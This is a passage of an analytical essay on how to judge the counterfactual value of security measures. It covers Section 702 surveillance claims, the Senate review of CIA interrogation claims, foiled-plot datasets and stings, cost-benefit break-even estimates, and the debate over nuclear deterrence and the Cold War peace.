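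The report's hedges also disappeared when other people repeated it, as had happened in 2013. The staff wrote that several threats to life and infrastructure were "thwarted or averted in part" because of searches for Americans. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog that argued for renewal, data from the searches had simply "thwarted" the threats. The government's claim about the president's briefing became stronger too. The staff wrote that articles "contained" the information, but by June the government was saying that more than 60% of the briefing relied on it, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026).

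The most detailed example of a useful search dates from 2023, when the FBI disrupted what the report calls a "potentially imminent" attack by an American who had researched specific infrastructure sites. Agents had first identified him less than a month earlier, and repeated searches helped them follow him as he changed messaging platforms. The case is a better answer to critics than any percentage because it describes a person, a plan and how the searches helped. It doesn't settle the argument about warrants, because agents might have had enough evidence to persuade a judge by the time they were searching for him repeatedly, although the first search could have been harder to justify.

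The FBI's cutbacks also provide some evidence about how vital its searches for Americans were. It made 119,383 of these searches in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, a fall of about 94% in three years. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thinks that new rules have mostly deterred unnecessary searches. It also worries that agents are avoiding useful ones because of the paperwork and the fear of punishment for a mistake, and that they could miss threats as a result, but it gives no example of a missed threat. If a large share of the 2022 searches had been vital, one might expect an example by now. This is weak evidence, though, because agents probably gave up the least promising searches first, and nobody may know yet what they missed. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that supporters and critics could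 not agree on how to interpret the numbers.

### The lapse of June 2026

Congress did not renew Section 702 before it expired on 12 June 2026, but the programme continued, so the lapse does not show what happens without it. *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, explains that existing court orders, and the directives that compel companies to hand over messages, remain in force until they run out. The surveillance court had approved the programme for another year in an opinion that Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) dates to 17 March. Collection can therefore continue until March 2027, as the Brennan Center pointed out when supporters of renewal warned that surveillance would "go dark" in June.

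With or without an attack, the few months after the lapse are therefore no evidence of whether the country can do without Section 702. The lapse could have had an effect if companies had stopped co-operating, and McDaniel reports that some lawmakers feared a long interruption while the courts dealt with a challenge. But advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. The surveillance court ruled in 2008 that directives issued under an earlier law remained in force after that law expired, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the court can still hold a company in contempt for refusing to comply.

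Congress had still not restored Section 702 by 4 December 2026, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the privacy site anoni.net. Senior intelligence officials had written to Congress that delay put lives at risk. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress took over in January, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Two leading Democrats on intelligence, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were also pressing for a vote before then, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Himes expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702".

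If the court's approval expires without a new law, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. That would be closer to a real test of the programme, because it would show what the programme provided that its substitutes do not. But information about what was lost would come mainly from the agencies, which want the law restored.

### The CIA's stronger claim

The claims for Section 702 were mostly that it had helped, whereas the CIA claimed that nothing but its interrogations would have worked. From 2002 to 2007 it used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39 of the 119 or more people it held in secret prisons. These techniques included keeping prisoners awake for days, shutting them in small boxes, and waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning. The CIA told the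 White House, Congress and the Justice Department that the techniques had produced "otherwise unavailable" intelligence that had "thwarted" plots and saved lives. Government lawyers relied on these statements when advising that the techniques were lawful.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence tested the claim in its *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program*, whose summary it published in December 2014. The committee's Democratic staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. They took 20 of the successes the agency had cited most often and prominently, and used its cables and emails to work out what it knew on each date and who had supplied the information.

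The committee found all 20 examples "wrong in fundamental respects". In some, the success had nothing to do with what a detainee said during or after the techniques. In the others, a detainee had supplied relevant information, but either the government already had it from another source or the detainee had given it before the techniques began. The CIA had chosen these examples to persuade people who could have stopped the programme, so the failure of all 20 is much more damaging than the failure of 20 cases picked at random would have been.

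### Padilla and the "dirty bomb"

José Padilla was an American whom the government accused of planning to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. The CIA credited his capture to its interrogation of Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it then believed to be a senior al-Qaeda figure. The dates are as follows:

| Date in 2002 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 March | Pakistani and American officers capture Abu Zubaydah |
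| Early April | Pakistani officials stop Padilla at Karachi airport and pass his name to the Americans as a suspicious traveller |
| 20–21 April | Abu Zubaydah tells FBI agents about two men with a plan for a radioactive bomb, describing them but not giving their real names |
| 8 May | The FBI arrests Padilla in Chicago |
| 1 August | The Justice Department approves the techniques |
| 4 August | The CIA begins using them on Abu Zubaydah |

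Padilla had been in custody for almost three months when the CIA began using the approved techniques, so they cannot have led to his arrest. The CIA admitted in its formal reply, written in 2013 and released with the Senate report, that it had let a mistaken claim about the timing appear in some of its statements.

But the CIA and the committee's Republican minority had a serious argument that coercion came before the information, even if the official programme did not. Abu Zubaydah's treatment had been harsh well before August. By the time he described the two men, CIA officers had kept him naked and deprived him of sleep, a method the agency later listed among its enhanced techniques. The committee replied that he had been allowed to sleep shortly before the session in question, and that the FBI agents were relying entirely on building rapport with him.

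The dates disprove the CIA's claim, which was about the techniques that government lawyers had approved. They leave open the broader question of whether harsh treatment in April helped to make the detainee talk, because he had two kinds of treatment within a few days and no record can separate their effects.

The two sides also disagreed about what the CIA already knew. The committee thought the report from Pakistan and other information in government files were enough to identify Padilla as a threat. The CIA answered that such a report means little until analysts have a reason to look at it, and that Abu Zubaydah gave them one. This seems right, but he did so in a conversation with the FBI, so that conversation deserves the credit.

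American intelligence agencies judged the plot infeasible. The committee traced the idea for the bomb to a satirical online article that told readers to enrich uranium by swinging it around their heads in a bucket. Prosecutors never charged Padilla over the plot, though a jury convicted him in 2007 of other terrorism offences.

### Who mentioned Zubair first?

The capture of Hambali, an Indonesian who linked al-Qaeda to militants in South-East Asia, is a harder case. In a September 2006 speech, President George W. Bush described a chain of interrogations. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 11 attacks, told the CIA that Majid Khan had delivered $50,000 to people working for Hambali. When officers confronted Khan, he confirmed this and gave them a description and telephone number for the recipient, Zubair. Thai authorities caught Zubair in June 2003, and his information helped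 them find Hambali in August.

The Senate committee found that the first two steps happened in the opposite order. Pakistani forces captured Khan on 5 March 2003, four days after Mohammed. The lead to Zubair came from Khan, who described the payment and gave Zubair's number while still in foreign rather than CIA custody. CIA interrogators, who were waterboarding Mohammed that month, then put Khan's account to him, and he confirmed it.

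The CIA argued that Mohammed had still supplied something important. Khan had described a delivery of money, and Mohammed explained that it was meant for Hambali, which showed the CIA why Zubair was worth finding. The committee replied that the agency already knew that Zubair was an associate of Hambali. In 2005 the head of the South-East Asia branch in the CIA's Counterterrorism Center said, "Frankly, we stumbled onto Hambali." If the CIA is right, Mohammed's confirmation may have helped officers to set priorities and perhaps saved them time. The phone records helped in roughly the same way when they confirmed numbers that the FBI already had, but such help falls well short of supplying intelligence that was "otherwise unavailable".

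The agency also credited this chain with stopping the "Second Wave", a plan to fly an airliner into a skyscraper in Los Angeles. But the man who was to lead that attack, Masran bin Arshad, had been in custody since early 2002, about a year before anyone interrogated Mohammed. The CIA replied that Hambali's capture had exposed a group of students in Karachi whom he might have used in later attacks. That may be a real benefit, but it is different from stopping the Los Angeles plot.

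### The replies

Six Republican members of the committee, led by its vice-chairman, Saxby Chambliss, published a long dissent. They pointed out that the staff had not interviewed the CIA officers who ran the programme. The majority said that a criminal investigation by the Justice Department had made interviews impossible, but that investigation ended in 2012, which left time for interviews before publication. The dissenters' objection was fair, because interviews might have explained why analysts ignored one report in a file and acted on another, which cables rarely record. But interviews would not have changed the fact that Padilla was arrested before August.

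They also accused the majority of hindsight. Someone who already knows which courier or plotter mattered can search millions of pages for his name, while an analyst at the time had thousands of names and no way to tell which were important. A detainee who picked out the right name contributed something even if it was already in the files. This is the best general objection to the committee's method, because "already in the files" can mean anything from a lead that officers were actively pursuing to an unread report.

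The CIA said that interrogators used the techniques to break a prisoner's resistance, so that he would co-operate in ordinary conversations for months or years afterwards, rather than to extract particular facts. During the sessions, it said, they often asked questions whose answers they already knew. If this account is right, a check on what detainees revealed during the harsh sessions would miss most of the benefit. The committee also looked at what they said later, and its verdict on the 20 examples covers both. It reported that seven of the 39 detainees produced no intelligence at all, and that others invented things.

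John Brennan, the CIA's director when the report came out, maintained that detainees who had undergone the techniques had provided intelligence that helped to stop attacks. But he told reporters it was "unknowable" whether the techniques had caused them to provide it. This was a large concession, because the CIA had told government lawyers for years that the techniques produced intelligence that was otherwise unavailable.

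### What dates can and cannot prove

A reviewer can test the CIA's claim that interrogation was necessary by checking dates, without having to imagine what might have happened or decide how dangerous a plot was. If officers already had a fact before an interrogation, they did not need the interrogation to obtain it. One earlier cable is enough to show this, provided that it contains the same fact and that somebody could reasonably have been expected to use it.

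This test can show that harsh treatment was unnecessary, but not that it was necessary. Suppose a prisoner reveals a name two weeks after the harsh treatment begins, and no earlier record contains it. The treatment may have made him talk, or he may have been about to talk anyway. If ordinary questioning had a 20% chance each week of producing the name, the chance of getting it would have been 36% within two weeks and 89% within ten. The 20% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Whether an eight-week delay would have mattered depends on how close the attack was. The CIA's inspector general reviewed the programme in 2004 and found no evidence that the plots it had uncovered were imminent.

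Hassan Ghul's case shows how hard it is to judge whether harsh interrogation worked. Kurdish forces captured him in Iraq in January 2004, and he gave the best account yet of the courier who years later led the CIA to Osama bin Laden before the agency had used any harsh techniques on him. The CIA then moved him to another prison and used them. It says he gave firmer details afterwards, while the Senate Intelligence Committee says the most valuable information came first. Both could be true, but once the harsh treatment had begun, there was no way to find out what he would have said in a third or fourth day of conversation.

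Comparing the 39 detainees with the other 80 or so doesn't solve the problem, because the CIA mostly used the techniques on people it thought knew the most and were holding back. The two groups would have produced different amounts of intelligence even under identical questioning. The committee's finding that the 20 examples were wrong is therefore better supported than its broader conclusion that the techniques were not an effective way to get intelligence. A fair reading is that the CIA failed to show that it needed the techniques, even after years of trying and with evidence it chose itself.

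The Zazi case, the best example for Section 702, passes the test that the CIA's examples failed, because no one has found a report earlier than Zazi's emails that would have led agents to him. It is still unclear whether a court would have let the government watch the courier's account before anyone knew that Zazi would write to it.

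## How many foiled plots would have become attacks?

An agency can prove that it alone uncovered a plot and still not know how much harm it averted, because that depends on what the plotters would have done next. Some plotters had a working bomb, while others had only talked about one. People who compile lists of foiled plots have to decide how much talk counts as a plot, so some totals are several times larger than others.

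### Why the totals differ

*Jihad on Main Street* (Lohmann, 2010) counted 26 jihadist plots and attacks against the American homeland since 9/11. At about the same time, *30 Terrorist Plots Foiled*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, listed 30, two of them foiled by what it called "sheer luck". *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) found 121 over nearly the same period.

Erik Dahl, a political scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, got a much higher number partly because he included plots against Americans abroad and plots by right-wing extremists. His full collection has 176 cases going back to 1987, gathered from press reports, court records and government statements. He left out hoaxes and people who had only supported a terrorist group, so he would have excluded Basaaly Moalin, the San Diego cab driver on the NSA's list of 54.

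Dahl called a plot unsuccessful if nobody carried it out "for whatever reason", or if the attack killed none of its targets and did no significant damage. His 176 unsuccessful plots therefore include many that were not foiled. People outside the plot, mostly police and intelligence officers, stopped 128 before an attempt. In 15 cases the plotters tried and failed, in nine they gave up, and in 24 the public record was too thin or contradictory to tell. Officials have been less careful to separate foiled plots from abandoned ones. In 2005 the White House published a list of disrupted al-Qaeda plots and scouting missions that included the arrest of Iyman Faris, who had wanted to destroy the Brooklyn Bridge. Dahl counts that plot among the nine because Faris had considered the idea and rejected it.

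Dahl uses the word "plot" loosely even in his case studies. One concerns six Yemeni-Americans from Lackawanna, near Buffalo, who had trained at an al-Qaeda camp in 2001. President Bush said their arrest had broken an al-Qaeda cell. They may have been dangerous, but Dahl reports that they were not planning any attack at the time.

Dahl later worked with Martha Crenshaw and Margaret Wilson on a narrower dataset, which they summarised in *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) for START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. They included only jihadist plots to use violence inside the United States, and found 121 between 1993 and 2017, which matches Dahl's earlier figure by coincidence. They called a plot "failed" if the plotters made a mistake or changed their minds, and "foiled" if anyone else intervened, including a relative or a passer-by. A plot could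 be partly both. They judged 82% wholly or partly foiled, while six plots simply failed. Fifteen succeeded completely and ten in part.

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, focused on what the plotters were like. His edited collection *Terrorism Since 9/11: The American Cases* began with about fifty studies of Islamist plots against the United States, including some at a very early stage. It separates out the plots that the authorities created or did a great deal to advance. In *The Terrorism Delusion* (2012), Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart noted that the case studies repeatedly described the plotters with words such as "incompetent" and "amateurish".

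Many foiled plotters were incompetent, but incompetent plotters are also the easiest to catch, so foiled plots are a poor guide to how capable terrorists are in general. People who acted alone, or possibly alone, had fewer accomplices who might turn out to be informants. In the START data, they had some success in 63% of cases, far more often than teams did.

The collections agree more on how plots came to light. Of the 89 plots inside the United States that Dahl classed as externally thwarted, 66 involved informants, undercover agents or tips from the public. Only 11 involved intercepted communications, and eight were discovered through a chance encounter, such as a customs officer's suspicions about a driver at the Canadian border. Informants also appear in many of Mueller's case studies. Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson, who assigned each foiled plot one main cause, attributed 36% to surveillance,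 29% to informants and 17% to tips from the community or family. Surveillance ranks higher in their count, perhaps because the label covers more than intercepted messages.

These findings partly conflict with *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11* (Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill, 2011), which credited the foiling of the plots on the Heritage Foundation's updated list "overwhelmingly" to better information sharing and intelligence gathering under President Bush. Informants do gather intelligence, but Dahl found that most plots ended because someone told the authorities about them, and few because an analyst connected scattered clues. He also warned that a list of failed plots cannot show which methods work best. Informants may have been just as common in the plots that succeeded.

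### From talk to attack

The START researchers studied 121 plots and could tell when the authorities discovered 114 of them. In 61 cases, the plotters were still only communicating their intent when they were discovered, and the authorities stopped 34 of these plots before the plotters got beyond trying to acquire weapons or skills. Another 30 plots were discovered only as the attackers were carrying them out.

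Twenty-five plots in the dataset at least partly succeeded, meaning that the attackers carried out some or all of the violence they intended, however many people died. If all 25 were among the 30 in which attackers set out undetected, then roughly five in six of those plots had at least some success.

The chance that someone who talks about an attack will try to carry it out is much harder to estimate. No list of plots includes the people who talk, lose interest and never attract attention. Dahl found only nine abandoned plots and remarks that people rarely learn of them. Leaving these cases out makes plotters look more determined than they are. An early arrest protects the public, but it also ends the plot before anyone can see how serious it was.

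### MI5's late-stage plots

Britain's domestic security service, MI5, avoids part of this problem by counting only "late-stage" plots. In October 2025 its director general, Ken McCallum, said that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 such plots since the start of 2020 and intervened in "many hundreds of developing threats", according to the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief*. This is still the latest count. The *Security minister statement on national security and threat level* repeated it in May 2026, and neither CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) nor Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* reported a new total from McCallum's annual speech in October 2026.

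A year earlier, the BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5* reported a figure of 43, which was higher because MI5 was then counting from 2017. If "late-stage" meant the same thing both times, at least 24 of the 43 plots date from 2017 to 2019. That is at least eight a year, compared with about three a year since. The count alone doesn't show whether terrorists planned fewer serious attacks, MI5 caught more plots before they reached a late stage, or MI5 missed some.

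MI5 disrupted eight late-stage plots in roughly the sixteen months to November 2022, while three attacks took place, according to RUSI's *The Evolving Terror Threat to the UK*. The official number of attacks since 2017 is sixteen (Jarvis, 2025, *Correction of Hansard*). These sixteen attacks are good evidence that Britain faced people able and willing to kill, and so that some of the 43 plots would have ended in violence, but they do not show how many.

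Outsiders can verify only part of MI5's claim. The agency has not published a list of the 19, and the closest thing to a definition may be a police chief's description of them as "goal-line saves" in the UK Defence Journal. Australia's security service, ASIO, is a little clearer about what it counts. According to The Nightly's *ASIO reveals 16 disrupted terror threats since Bondi shootings*, it counts 33 major plots since 2014, meaning ones where an attack was imminent or the planning was advanced, though its director cautioned that this is not "a comprehensive measure of our success".

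When a British plot leads to a trial, anyone can examine the evidence. Arrest figures are public too, but they are a bad proxy for the number of plots. The Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026) records 3,034 terrorism-related arrests in Great Britain in 2025, about twelve times as many as the year before. Police made 2,779 of them over support for Palestine Action, a protest group that the government had banned in July. The other 255 arrests were 2% more than the previous year's total.

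The Home Office explains that too much detail about sensitive techniques could help terrorists avoid detection. This is a good reason to hide methods, but a weaker one for not saying which publicly tried cases are among the 19. Some claims are impossible to check. McCallum said in 2026 that investigating a radicalised 13-year-old in Britain had enabled a foreign partner to "prevent a lethal attack", but the press reports name neither the country nor the plot.

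The security minister did name one of the 19, an Islamic State-inspired plan to shoot Jewish people in Manchester. A jury convicted two men over it in December 2025. The ringleader, Walid Saadaoui, had ordered the guns from an undercover operative he believed was a fellow extremist.

### The dispute over stings

American agents have used this method often. The START researchers found 12 plots that the authorities knew about from the first stage and allowed to continue to the last. In most of them, undercover officers supplied weapons that did not work, then waited for the suspect to collect them or try to set off the bomb. Those devices endangered no one, so the value of such a sting depends entirely on what the suspect would have done if he had never met the officers.

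Critics say that informants supplied both the plan and the means to people who could never have acted alone. Their best example is a 2009 plot to bomb synagogues in the Bronx and attack military aircraft at Newburgh, north of New York City. Dahl, writing from early accounts, says that the four men apparently came to the authorities' attention by trying to recruit an informant. But the trial showed that the informant had offered the leading suspect, James Cromitie, $250,000 and provided the fake bombs. Cromitie avoided him for weeks, then returned after losing his job. The jury still convicted all four men, and an appeals court upheld the verdicts. The trial judge, Colleen McMahon, wrote that "the real lead conspirator was the United States" when she ordered the release of three of them in 2023.

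Officials reply that someone willing to detonate a bomb he believes is real would eventually have found a real accomplice. The Fort Dix case in New Jersey supports this argument better than the Newburgh case does. In 2006, an employee at an electronics shop saw a customer's video of men chanting and firing what looked like automatic rifles, so the men had been training before the FBI sent in an informant. After about fifteen months, agents arrested them when two of them tried to buy assault rifles at the informant's flat. In the Manchester case, Saadaoui was also paying for the guns rather than being paid to take them.

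The FBI investigated Omar Mateen in 2013 and introduced informants to him, but closed the case. In 2016 he killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. His case is a reason to worry about abandoning stings, because it shows that a suspect can go on to attack without help from the FBI. However, nobody has published a count of similar suspects who never attacked.

A guilty verdict does not prove that a plot would have become an attack. When a defendant in an American court claims entrapment, the jury considers whether he was already disposed to commit the crime, but a man disposed to bomb a synagogue may still have had little chance of ever doing it.

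A defendant caught with a fake bomb in a sting might otherwise have bought a gun or driven a van into a crowd. Both sides tend to overlook this, because prosecutors describe the explosion a real bomb would have caused and critics answer that the defendant could not have built one. The START researchers found that bombings were more common among foiled attacks and armed assaults among successful ones. If the defendant would have attacked without the sting, a shooting or stabbing was more likely than the bombing described in court.

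The most useful evidence for narrowing this dispute would be a record of what suspects did before they met an informant, especially whether they had looked for weapons or chosen a target. It would also help to know how many people refuse an undercover offer. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of those who would have found real accomplices accept, but only 10% of those who would never have acted. Acceptance is then evidence of real danger, with a likelihood ratio of 8 to 1. If a large payment raises the second figure to 40%, the ratio falls to 2 to 1. The probability that someone who accepts is dangerous also depends on how many of the people approached were dangerous. If one in fifty was, the probability is about 14% without the payment and about 4% with it. The FBI has files from which someone could estimate the real figures.

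The most direct test would follow people whom the FBI investigated for similar talk and then left alone. The officials would be largely right if a substantial share of these people later attacked or sought weapons elsewhere, and the critics would be if almost none did. Agents presumably drop the suspects who worry them least, which would skew the comparison, but reviewers with security clearance could compare cases that looked alike when agents decided whether to drop them.

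### How many attacks must a measure avert?

Governments have to set budgets without knowing any of this. Mueller and Stewart proposed a way round the problem in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They put the yearly benefit of a security measure at

benefit = chance of an attack × cost of the attack × share of the risk removed

A security measure pays for itself if its benefit exceeds its cost. Since nobody knows the chance of an attack, researchers calculated how high the annual chance would have to be for the benefit to equal the cost. A probability can't exceed one, so a result above one is the expected number of attacks per year.

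They applied this to the roughly $75 billion a year that the United States was spending on homeland security above its pre-9/11 level. They assumed that the extra spending removed 45% of the risk, on top of the 50% that older measures removed. Their smallest case was the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010, which they assumed would have done $100 million of damage if it had worked. The break-even point is then $75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year, more than four a day.

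Mueller and Stewart describe the 1,667 as attacks that the spending would have to deter, prevent, foil or protect against. Strictly, it is the number that would succeed if there were no security measures at all. The extra spending removes 45% of them, so it has to avert 750. The same calculation for larger attacks, with their figure of about $200 billion for one like 9/11, gives very different answers:

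| Loss from one attack | Attacks without any security | Attacks the extra spending must avert |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| $5 billion | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| $200 billion | One every 14 months | One every 2.7 years |

No list of foiled plots comes near 750 a year. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security*, Dahl (2021) counts 230 thwarted attacks in the United States in the twenty years after 9/11, or about 12 a year. Even if every attack would otherwise have succeeded and caused $100 million in damage, stopping them would have saved about $1.2 billion a year.

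The bottom row shows the main objection. The extra spending paid for itself if it prevented one attack like 9/11 every 2.7 years. For attacks ten times as costly, perhaps with a nuclear weapon, preventing one every 27 years would be enough. Mueller and Stewart answer that 9/11 was an extreme outlier and that plotters since then have shown nothing like the skill needed to repeat it. They are right about the plotters on the lists, but an event this rare could easily be absent from twenty years of records.

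The figure of 750 also includes attacks averted by deterrence, which lists of foiled plots don't record, so 12 a year is too low to compare with it. Sceptics can point out that terrorists deterred by airport security could have attacked trains or shopping centres instead, and that few did. This makes it less likely that many terrorists were deterred, though some may have feared arrest wherever they struck.

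The $100 million may also be too low, because an attack frightens millions of people who were nowhere near it. They may avoid city centres or drive instead of taking a safer flight. If fear raised the cost of a Times Square bombing tenfold, the extra spending would have to avert 75 such attacks a year rather than 750. Mueller has long argued that officials' warnings create much of this fear. If he is right, publicising every foiled plot adds to the cost that security measures are supposed to reduce.

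Dividing the whole $75 billion by one kind of attack also hides differences between measures. Following up a tip from a shop employee is cheap and may stop a shooting, even if a much more expensive programme stops nothing. A smaller budget gives a more useful test. The British government is adding £300 million for counter-terrorism policing and £600 million for the intelligence agencies over its current spending period. If preventing a typical attack saves £100 million, the extra £900 million has to prevent nine attacks to break even. If a late-stage plot has an even chance of succeeding when nobody intervenes, the police and agencies would have to disrupt 18 more plots, almost as many as MI5 and the police stopped between the start of 2020 and October 2025. But McCallum says that hostile states now take up about as much of MI5's effort as terrorism does, so perhaps half as many disrupted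 plots would be enough.

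## Did nuclear deterrence prevent a third world war?

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an enemy from attacking by threatening nuclear retaliation. No agency can publish a list of the wars it prevented, so its defenders have to argue from the fact that the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, and from a theory of why they did not.

### The long peace

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this absence of war the "long peace". He knew the name was awkward, and in a passage quoted by E-International Relations, he listed the "devastating limited wars" and ideological hatreds of the same years. He meant only that the great powers had not fought one another. Just after the Berlin Wall fell, Van Evera's article *Primed for Peace* called 45 years of peace between Europe's two blocs "a new European record".

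The case that nuclear weapons prevented a third world war is strongest when it combines the historical record with an explanation of how deterrence works. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals, yet their crises over Berlin, Cuba and the Middle East did not lead to war, as similar crises had in 1914. Governments start wars they think they can profit from, and before 1945 they could usually imagine a quick victory. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order*, nuclear weapons "left no room for doubt about their effects", which made clever plans for a surprise attack less tempting.

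The political scientist Kenneth Waltz became the best-known defender of the view that nuclear deterrence prevents war. In 1983 he and Robert Art put the probability of war between America and Russia at "practically nil", because of each side's military preparations and the fear of escalation to nuclear war. He also applied the argument to any country that acquired the bomb. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, quotes him as expecting nuclear weapons to induce "caution in any state", and "especially in weak ones". His supporters often cite China. Both superpowers had considered bombing its nuclear programme because they thought Mao was dangerous, but according to Good Authority, a political science site, Chinese foreign policy arguably became less disruptive after China had the bomb.

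Lebow and Stein (1995), in *Deterrence and the Cold War*, point out that in 1979 Waltz attributed the peace to bipolarity, the division of power between only two dominant states. By 1990 he was calling nuclear weapons one of the "twin pillars" of the peace. The peace had not changed in the meantime, which suggests that it is little help in choosing between explanations.

### Was conventional war frightening enough?

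John Mueller's 1988 paper *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* makes the main case against the claim that nuclear deterrence prevented a third world war. Mueller accepts that governments built the weapons partly to deter such a war, but he thinks one was unlikely even without them. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people and destroyed the three regimes that started it. The only countries able to start another were its two biggest winners, and both were fairly content with what they had. Soviet ideology favoured subversion and revolution over invading a major power. Both sides also believed that a small war could easily become a large one, and the Korean War reinforced that belief.

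A nuclear war would have been worse than a conventional one, but Mueller argues that the prospect of a conventional war was enough to deter. In his analogy, jumping from the 50th floor is more terrifying than jumping from the 5th, but anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying will do neither.

His most concrete evidence concerns American industry. During the war the United States sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and almost 2,000 locomotives while fighting Germany and Japan itself. Even if the Red Army had overrun Western Europe, it could not have stopped the Americans from mobilising across the Atlantic and wearing it down, as they had Japan after Pearl Harbor. Stalin admired production figures and understood this American advantage well.

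The early post-war years are also close to a test of whether conventional forces could deter an attack. The Soviet Union had few atomic bombs or none, and some Americans wanted to attack it before it could build more. According to Mueller, General Omar Bradley and others called this "folly", because the Soviets could reply by invading Western Europe and starting an "extended, bloody and horrible" struggle. The prospect of another conventional war thus helped to restrain a government that had the bomb. But the Soviet side offers no matching test, because Stalin never faced an America without nuclear weapons after August 1945.

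Mueller admits that the memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second. He answers that Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States would never have started the Second, and that the trouble came from countries that wanted more territory. His argument therefore depends mostly on countries being content with what they have. But he also says the countries that began both world wars expected to avoid a long war of attrition, which leaves room for Waltz's argument. Unlike a contented government, an ambitious or desperate one has a use for a plan to win quickly, and nuclear weapons make it much harder to believe such a plan would work.

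Mueller concedes that nuclear weapons would probably have made a major war less likely if another Hitler had taken power or an enormous crisis had broken out in Central Europe. He calls this "extra insurance against unlikely calamity", but insurance against a calamity of this size may be worth a great deal. Suppose there was a 10% chance of another world war between 1945 and 1990 without nuclear weapons, and the weapons cut it to 5%. Mueller would be right that the peace would almost certainly have held without them, but they would still have prevented 2.5 million deaths in expectation if the war had been as deadly as the Second World War. The expected deaths from any catastrophe the weapons might themselves cause, by accident or in a crisis, have to be subtracted from that benefit.

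Thirty years later, in the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, Mueller complained that the whole theory of deterrence rests on "a grand counterfactual". This is true, but his own theory also needs one, that conventional weapons would have had the same effect. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences says nobody can prove or disprove that assumption.

### Where the explanations disagree

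All these theories predict peace between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, so the absence of a war does not favor one theory over another. They make different predictions about other countries and other periods.

If bipolarity kept the peace, the danger of war between great powers should have risen after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. No two great powers have fought a major war since then. This is evidence that peace between them does not require bipolarity, although one power dominated the world for much of that time and there have been several strong powers only recently.

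Trade and shared institutions explain peace within the West better than peace between the superpowers. *The Democratic Peace Unraveled* presents evidence that advanced capitalism accounts for both democracy and the rarity of war between democracies. This could explain why France and Germany stopped fighting, but the Soviet Union was neither capitalist nor democratic, and it traded little with the United States. A broader version credits American power and the alliances, institutions and norms the United States promoted. Mueller (2020) disputes that version too, and instead credits a general aversion to war. NATO's effect is particularly hard to separate from that of nuclear weapons, because the American promise to defend Europe included using them if necessary.

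Conventional armies may also deserve some of the credit. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* notes that NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, both spent enormous sums each year preparing for a conventional attack. Neither expected the other to hold back just because nuclear weapons existed. Some of that spending may have been wasted, but if it helped deter an invasion, nuclear weapons were not the only deterrent.

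The disagreement between Waltz and Mueller is clearest in countries that are unhappy with their borders. Mueller's theory implies that such countries have less reason for restraint, whereas Waltz's implies that they will be careful with any opponent that has the bomb. In 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, which had no nuclear weapons, but it has not gone to war with the NATO countries that armed Ukraine. This fits Waltz somewhat better, and memories of the Second World War were not enough to keep Russia's leaders from starting a very large war. It does not refute Mueller, whose 1988 forecast was that war on the scale of the Second World War was becoming obsolete. NATO's conventional forces, which are much stronger than Ukraine's, could also explain why Russia has not attacked it.

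### What deterrence leaves behind

Researchers distinguish two kinds of deterrence. General deterrence dissuades opponents from considering an attack at all, so observers see no crisis. Immediate deterrence dissuades an opponent who is already considering a particular attack.

Nuclear weapons would prevent a world war mainly through general deterrence, which discourages governments from even planning an attack, but this leaves almost no evidence. A government that was deterred from planning an attack behaves the same way as one that never wanted to attack. Immediate deterrence is much easier to study because there are threats, troop movements and cables to examine. But it comes into play only after general deterrence has failed, so studying those cases leaves out the opponents whom general deterrence discouraged.

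Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, shows that selection effects can reverse the apparent relationship between strong threats and success, as well as make the evidence incomplete. His argument assumes that leaders suffer politically if they make a public threat and then back down, for example because voters or colleagues think less of them. An opportunist who wants an easy gain without a fight will therefore avoid challenging a country that seems likely to resist. A challenger that starts a crisis with such a country anyway is probably determined, and a further threat is unlikely to stop it.

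An invented example shows the reversal. Two countries each face 100 potential challengers, 90 opportunistic and 10 determined. Everyone expects the first country to resist and the second to give way. In each crisis, the threatened country responds with a threat of its own. The opportunists who challenged the first country believe its threat and back down. Some of the opportunists who challenged the second attack because they do not believe its threat.

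| | Expected to resist | Expected to give way |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists who start a crisis | 5 of 90 | 50 of 90 |
| Determined challengers who start a crisis | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Crises | 13 | 60 |
| Challengers who back down | 5 | 40 |
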